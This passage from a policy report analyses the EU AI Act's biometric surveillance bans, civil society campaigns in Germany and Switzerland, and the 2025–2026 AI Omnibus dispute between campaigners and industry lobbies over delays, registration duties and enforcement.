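| Sorting people by biometric data | Duty to inform people | Banned for sensitive or protected characteristics, with an exception for therapy | Banned for inferring certain characteristics, such as race, religion or sexual orientation, with exceptions for police |
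| Collecting face images indiscriminately to build recognition databases | Not covered | Banned | Banned |

Under Article 5 of the final Act, police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency police can start without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. Police can use live identification only if their member state has passed a law allowing it, and that law can be stricter than the Act.

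Police may run retrospective searches only if these are linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat or a missing person, and they must request approval within 48 hours. They need no approval for the first identification of a possible suspect from evidence directly linked to the offence. The ban on live identification does not cover shops that use cameras to recognise people, though data protection law still applies to them.

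The ban on emotion recognition covers an employer who monitors staff but not a border guard who uses a supposed lie detector on a traveller. This distinction is odd because the technology works no better at a border than in an office. The ban on biometric categorisation has a similar gap for police.

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and two days later the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets them. For example, a call centre may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but this ban does not cover its customers' voices. The guidelines are stricter on face databases. A collection of indiscriminately gathered images can fall under the ban if it is usable for face recognition, even if it also has another purpose.

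Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), by EDRi's Ella Jakubowska, calls the bans "full of holes". Jakubowska welcomes the precedent that the EU can ban some uses of AI outright, but fears the Act will serve as a blueprint for live face recognition, which no EU country had explicitly allowed before. That fear is reasonable, but the Act itself gives police no new powers, and before 2025 no EU law specifically required governments to limit live identification to listed crimes.

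### Did the campaign move Parliament?

Parliament's 2023 position gave the campaigners most of what they had asked for in May 2022. That month, organisations from four countries had met several members of Parliament, including Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who jointly led the work on the Act.

After the meeting, Tudorache announced amendments for a broader ban and called remote identification "clearly highly intrusive". The campaign reported that Brando Benifei also supported a ban, though it quoted only Tudorache. Reclaim Your Face saw this as evidence of its petition's influence. The meeting may have helped, but the same account says that Tudorache acted after hearing from colleagues in a majority of the political groups, several of whom had already promised amendments for a full ban.

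Much of this support predated the letter. By April 2021, 116 members of Parliament had written in support of limits on such uses of AI. In June 2021 the EU's two main data protection bodies called for a ban, and that October Parliament called for one in a non-binding resolution. The data protection bodies probably had an important influence of their own, because they officially advise on EU laws and were not promoting a petition. One of them, the European Data Protection Supervisor, had called for a halt to automated recognition in public spaces before the petition opened.

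The campaign's claim to have influenced the Commission's draft is plausible too. According to EDRi's *ECI*, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said in 2020 that existing law already protected people. By April 2021 the campaigners were thanking the Commission for accepting a ban in principle. EDRi had been calling for one since May 2020, earlier than most, so it deserves some credit for putting the idea on the agenda. The timing alone can't show how much it added to the efforts of data protection authorities and sympathetic politicians.

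The campaign may have influenced Parliament, but it did not persuade the governments, which restored the exceptions in the trilogue. The campaigners say that France in particular fought for police powers ahead of the 2024 Paris Olympics.

### Germany and Switzerland after the Act

Because the Act leaves live identification to national law, the dispute has moved to the member states. In Germany it concerns the power to identify people live with cameras and the power to compare a wanted person's photograph with pictures on the internet.

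In September 2024, when Olaf Scholz's government wanted to introduce biometric searches of the internet, Digitale Gesellschaft published an open letter against them. AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty also opposed them. The next interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, revived the plan in 2025. A new alliance including the Chaos Computer Club, Amnesty and AlgorithmWatch asked the government to stop it, according to heise online's *Massive criticism of Dobrindt's new edition of the "security package"*. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, AlgorithmWatch's head of policy, said in a statement published by the Humanistische Union, a civil liberties organisation, that Dobrindt was in effect proposing a gigantic database of faces from the internet, including those of people who appear only in the background of someone else's picture.

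AlgorithmWatch's most useful contribution here was commissioning a technical report. The AI Act bans AI systems that build face databases by collecting images indiscriminately, so the government's plan is lawful only if police can search the internet for a face without such a database. The report concluded that this is not technically feasible, which is much harder for the government to dismiss than a general appeal to privacy. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, examined the report and found that other experts agreed with it on all the essential points.

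In spring 2026 the interior and justice ministries presented three bills covering internet searches and automated analysis of police data. The government tightened one of them to require a judge's order, rather than just a prosecutor's, for a search in a criminal investigation. AlgorithmWatch wants the government to withdraw all three bills, while the Greens would accept internet searches under certain conditions. Baack (2026), in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*, reports that AlgorithmWatch collected more than 167,000 signatures against the bills in under three months and delivered them on 8 July, the day of the first reading. That is over twice as many as the European petition gathered in nearly a year and a half, though an ordinary petition is far easier to sign.

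The Bundestag's interior committee heard experts on the plans on 21 September 2026. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, emphasises the experts who consider the bills unconstitutional. The Bundestag's own summary, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026), describes views ranging from approval to complete rejection. The three bills were still in committee at that point.

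The campaigners have already lost on live facial recognition. A separate bill lets the Federal Police use it, as taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reported in July. The force guards Germany's borders, airports and railway stations, including Südkreuz. The Bundestag had to repeat the vote because of a mishap and passed the bill on 25 September. This time the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, also agreed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). Five years earlier, a German government had promised to rule out biometric recognition in public.

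Switzerland is outside the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its police, and Swiss people without an EU passport could not sign the European petition. Some cantonal police forces were already using biometric recognition in 2021, according to AlgorithmWatch Switzerland's *Reclaim Your Face*. AlgorithmWatch Switzerland has since campaigned with Amnesty's Swiss section and the Swiss Digitale Gesellschaft for bans in cities and cantons, whose parliaments can act without waiting for a national law.

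## Where do the groups clash with industry lobbies?

The groups and industry have clashed most directly over the AI Omnibus. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the main duties for high-risk systems were due to start. Industry associations wanted more time and fewer duties, while AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and their partners wanted the EU to leave the AI Act alone. The groups could not stop the law, which gave industry the delay, but it still requires providers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules to register them publicly.

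### Industry's case

Industry's best argument concerns the missing technical standards, which are meant to make the Act's general requirements concrete. A company that follows an official standard can presume that its system complies. Without one, it has to interpret the law on its own and may later find that the authorities disagree. That is a bigger problem for a firm of ten people than for one with a legal department. SMEunited, an association of small businesses, therefore argued that the duties should start only once standards and official guidance were available. The standards were late, and several governments were slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules, as Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament.

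The second complaint is cost. Before proposing the AI Act, the Commission had estimated that compliance would cost companies €10,000 at most. In 2025 it acknowledged that several of its estimates might have been too low. It calculated that the omnibus could save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from dropping companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Delaying the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million, though a delay mostly postpones costs.

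Manufacturers also object to overlapping laws. Machines and medical devices must already meet EU product safety rules, and a company that builds AI into them may have to prove much the same thing twice. On 12 March 2026, several business organisations asked Parliament and the Council to put the AI requirements for such products into the product laws. The campaigners answered that this would break up the AI Act and weaken the protection of fundamental rights, especially in medicine. The Standing Committee of European Doctors shared the concern about weaker protection.

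Industry groups disagreed with one another. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the high-risk duties to start a full year after the standards were ready. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google, Intel and Meta, preferred fixed dates. The European Digital SME Alliance called the omnibus a step forward but wanted public authorities to favour European suppliers, which would go against the interests of CCIA's American members.

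For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas conducted 15 interviews and held a workshop with 15 participants from companies, associations and civil society in September and October 2025. Most companies supported the risk-based approach but struggled to apply it. They were unsure whether their products counted as high-risk, and who was responsible when one firm modified another's model. Civil society organisations feared that "simplification" would become a way to weaken protections. Both sides wanted standards, timely guidance and more support from public institutions.

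The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks. This may have affected which companies took part. The sample is also too small to show how common each problem is or what it costs. But the agreement on standards and guidance is credible, because the civil society participants had no reason to make excuses for companies.

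### Money and access

The groups have far less money than the companies they oppose. EDRi took in €2.47 million in 2025, while CCIA Europe alone represents several of the richest companies in the world. Such companies can also afford lobbyists to follow the Council's opaque negotiations.

*Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official. Ruby had heard that the Council was withdrawing some of the Commission's proposals for the Digital Omnibus, the wider package that includes the AI Omnibus, and asked whether there was time to discuss it.

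Duffy's article came from joint research by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which both campaign against corporate influence. Corporate Europe Observatory also signed one of the letters against the AI Omnibus. The email is still good evidence that Meta learned early what the governments were doing and knew whom to ask about it, but it does not show that the official did anything in response. Duffy also argues that the Commission's proposal largely matched what big technology companies wanted. That is a reason for suspicion, but a match between a demand and a law does not prove influence, whether the demand came from companies or campaigners.

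### The high-risk exemption

The two sides differ most clearly over Article 49(2). The Commission's 2021 draft treated every system intended for a listed use, such as hiring or education, as high-risk. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a provider may decide that a system with a listed use is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

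The coalition opposed the exemption during the trilogues because it lets a provider decide whether its own product is harmless, and the provider saves money if it decides that it is. There is still a reasonable case for the exemption, since a program that only converts job applications into a single file format has little influence on who gets the job, and full high-risk duties would be excessive.

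As a safeguard, lawmakers required any provider that exempts its system to write down its reasons, which a national authority can ask to see. Under Article 49(2), the provider must also register itself and the system in the EU's public database. Registration matters because an authority can only ask for the reasons if it knows the system exists. Journalists and campaigners depend on the database even more, because they have no right to see the reasons.

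The Commission's 2025 proposal would have removed the duty to register but kept the duty to write down the reasons. Connect Europe and GSMA supported the change. According to CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard*, the Commission estimated that it would save each company an average of €100, or about two and a half hours of work. Even a small firm can afford that, so the groups had a much stronger argument on this point.

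### The letters against the omnibus

Campaigners began writing letters months before the Commission presented its plans on 19 November 2025. In July, they published a joint letter, hosted on EDRi's website, against delaying or reopening the AI Act. On 13 November, 127 organisations accused the Commission of trying to "covertly dismantle" Europe's digital protections, according to European Civic Forum's *Joint letter* (2025). The number had risen to 133 in EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025). This letter also covered data protection and other digital laws.

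EDRi wanted lawmakers to reject the AI Omnibus entirely, but in February 2026 it joined ECNL, AlgorithmWatch and others in a letter that asked lawmakers at least to keep Article 49(2). Fifty-two organisations and eight individual experts signed the letter, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, trade unions, the European Disability Forum and Norway's equality ombud.

The Council restored the registration duty on 13 March, and Parliament's two responsible committees did so on 18 March. The EU's data protection bodies had also opposed the deletion in January, before the campaigners' letter, and the European Economic and Social Committee thought that a provider's decision to exempt itself should not remain purely internal. Lawmakers could easily give way because there were so many objections and so little money was at stake.

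The groups returned to their larger demand as trilogues were about to begin. On 15 April, 41 signatories, including AlgorithmWatch, asked all three institutions to reject the omnibus, according to EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026). They welcomed the return of registration but complained that both Parliament and the Council wanted to leave useful details out of the database, such as the countries where a system is on sale and the provider's reason for exempting it.

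The groups' objection to the procedure was strong. The Commission's own guidelines require an impact assessment for any proposal with a major impact. The Commission had not carried one out because, it said, the amendments were technical. Yet it expected them to save companies hundreds of millions of euros, and it proposed to postpone the most important part of the law.

The demand for outright rejection was less convincing. The letter does not discuss the missing standards or explain how a small company should have managed without them in August 2026. The demand also had little chance of success, since the parliamentary committees had approved their version by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. BEUC, the Disability Forum and the trade unions had all signed in February but did not sign in April. This may be because a narrow request is easier for a broad coalition to support, though they may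 have had other reasons.

The negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but did not reach a deal until 7 May. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to disagreement about the list of product laws. Access Now, Amnesty, AlgorithmWatch, EDRi and five other organisations then called on Parliament and the governments to vote the deal down. Parliament adopted it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

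### What each side won

The table compares the main demands with the published law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Issue | Industry | Campaigners | Published law | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | A delay; CCIA Europe proposed the two dates that became law | No delay | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Industry |
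| Registration of self-exempted systems | Telecoms associations: abolish it | Keep it in full | Kept, with less information required | Campaigners |
| AI in regulated products | Move the rules into product laws | Keep the rules in the AI Act | Machinery moves; other products stay, but the Commission can remove duplicate duties | Industry, in part |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Telecoms associations: end companies' duty | BEUC: keep the duty | Companies must support learning but need not guarantee any level | Neither |
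| Sensitive data used to detect bias | CCIA Europe: allow it | BEUC: do not extend it to all AI systems | Allowed for all AI systems, but only if strictly necessary | Industry, with safeguards |

The delay is industry's most important gain. The Commission's proposal set two dates as the latest the high-risk duties could start, with an earlier start possible if the standards were ready. Parliament and the Council made the dates fixed. Companies now know when the rules begin, but people affected by high-risk systems will have to wait until then even if the standards arrive early. For listed uses, the duties start 16 months later than under the original Act.

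If a type of high-risk system was on the market before the deadline, the law lets its provider keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company that first sells a recruitment program in November 2027 can therefore still sell it to private employers in 2029. The delay gives companies 16 more months to bring such systems to market.

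Industry got only part of what it wanted. Machinery makers will still face AI requirements, because the Commission must write equivalent ones into the machinery rules by August 2028. Medical devices remain under the AI Act, at least for now. CCIA Europe wanted companies to have a year to start marking AI-generated content from systems already on the market, but the law gives them four months.

The omnibus also adds a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal. It covers "nudifier" tools, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended for either purpose, or a general image generator that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. The ban has applied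 since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

Parliament and the Council both added this ban in March, and the April letter does not mention it, so it would be wrong to count it as a victory for the coalition. The ban also made it harder to vote against the whole omnibus, because if Parliament had done so in June, as the groups advised, it would have needed another law to introduce the ban.

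Businesses were also dissatisfied. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's wider effort to cut regulation. Many found it too slow and complicated. Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, complained that it was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and argues that the EU has gained time without fixing the problem.

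That judgement is fair about the content of most high-risk duties, which will eventually apply much as before, but it understates what a delay could change. Companies now have until December 2027 to ask for further changes to rules that nobody has yet had to follow, and the Commission is already reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws.

### Who gets to question companies?

The groups lost a less-noticed argument about enforcement. Article 77 of the AI Act lets equality bodies, national human rights institutions and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain the documents that companies and authorities must keep under the Act about high-risk systems. In the April letter, the campaigners warned that the omnibus would stop these bodies from requesting the documents directly.

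Under the published law, a fundamental rights body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must answer without undue delay. Lawmakers presented this as a way to improve cooperation between authorities. A body that can already demand information from companies under another law keeps that power, so the damage will vary between countries. An equality body with strong investigative powers loses little, but a weaker one now depends on another authority whenever it wants to look into, for example, a recruitment program that seems to reject older applicants.

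The omnibus also moves some enforcement from national authorities to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including police and border systems. If a national authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's supervision breaks the law, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Members of the public can still complain.

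Campaigners could benefit from this if the AI Office is more willing to confront large companies than an understaffed national regulator would be. But if it is reluctant, they will have fewer regulators to turn to. The law says the Office should have adequate resources but doesn't set an amount.

### The dispute over data protection

On the same day as the AI Omnibus, the Commission published a data omnibus that would change the EU's rules on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity. The institutions are still negotiating it. Early in 2026, Cyprus held the Council presidency and led an attempt by several governments to reverse some of the Commission's changes, which prompted the email from Meta's lobbyist. Ireland had taken over the presidency by autumn, and netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* reports that on 21 October the governments agreed on a position that would make it easier to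 train AI on personal data.

Duffy blames Ireland and Germany for the change of direction. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had said at a September 2025 award ceremony for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Germany wanted to give AI the training data it needs while respecting authors.

On 19 November 2026, a year after the proposal, a new coalition urged EU lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification. The signatories described themselves as civil society organisations, consumer associations, trade unions, researchers, companies and individuals. In *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026), published by one of the signatories, the French human rights league LDH, they argue that the changes would weaken data protection and the confidentiality of communications. They also think the proposal would fail to simplify the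 rules, because redefining established legal concepts creates more complexity and uncertainty.

At the end of November, heise online's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reported that a broad European alliance was asking Parliament and the governments to reject the disputed parts of the Digital Omnibus. Some businesses want to stop it for the opposite reason. In *Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv urges governments to halt it because the negotiations have moved too far from the Commission's original plan.
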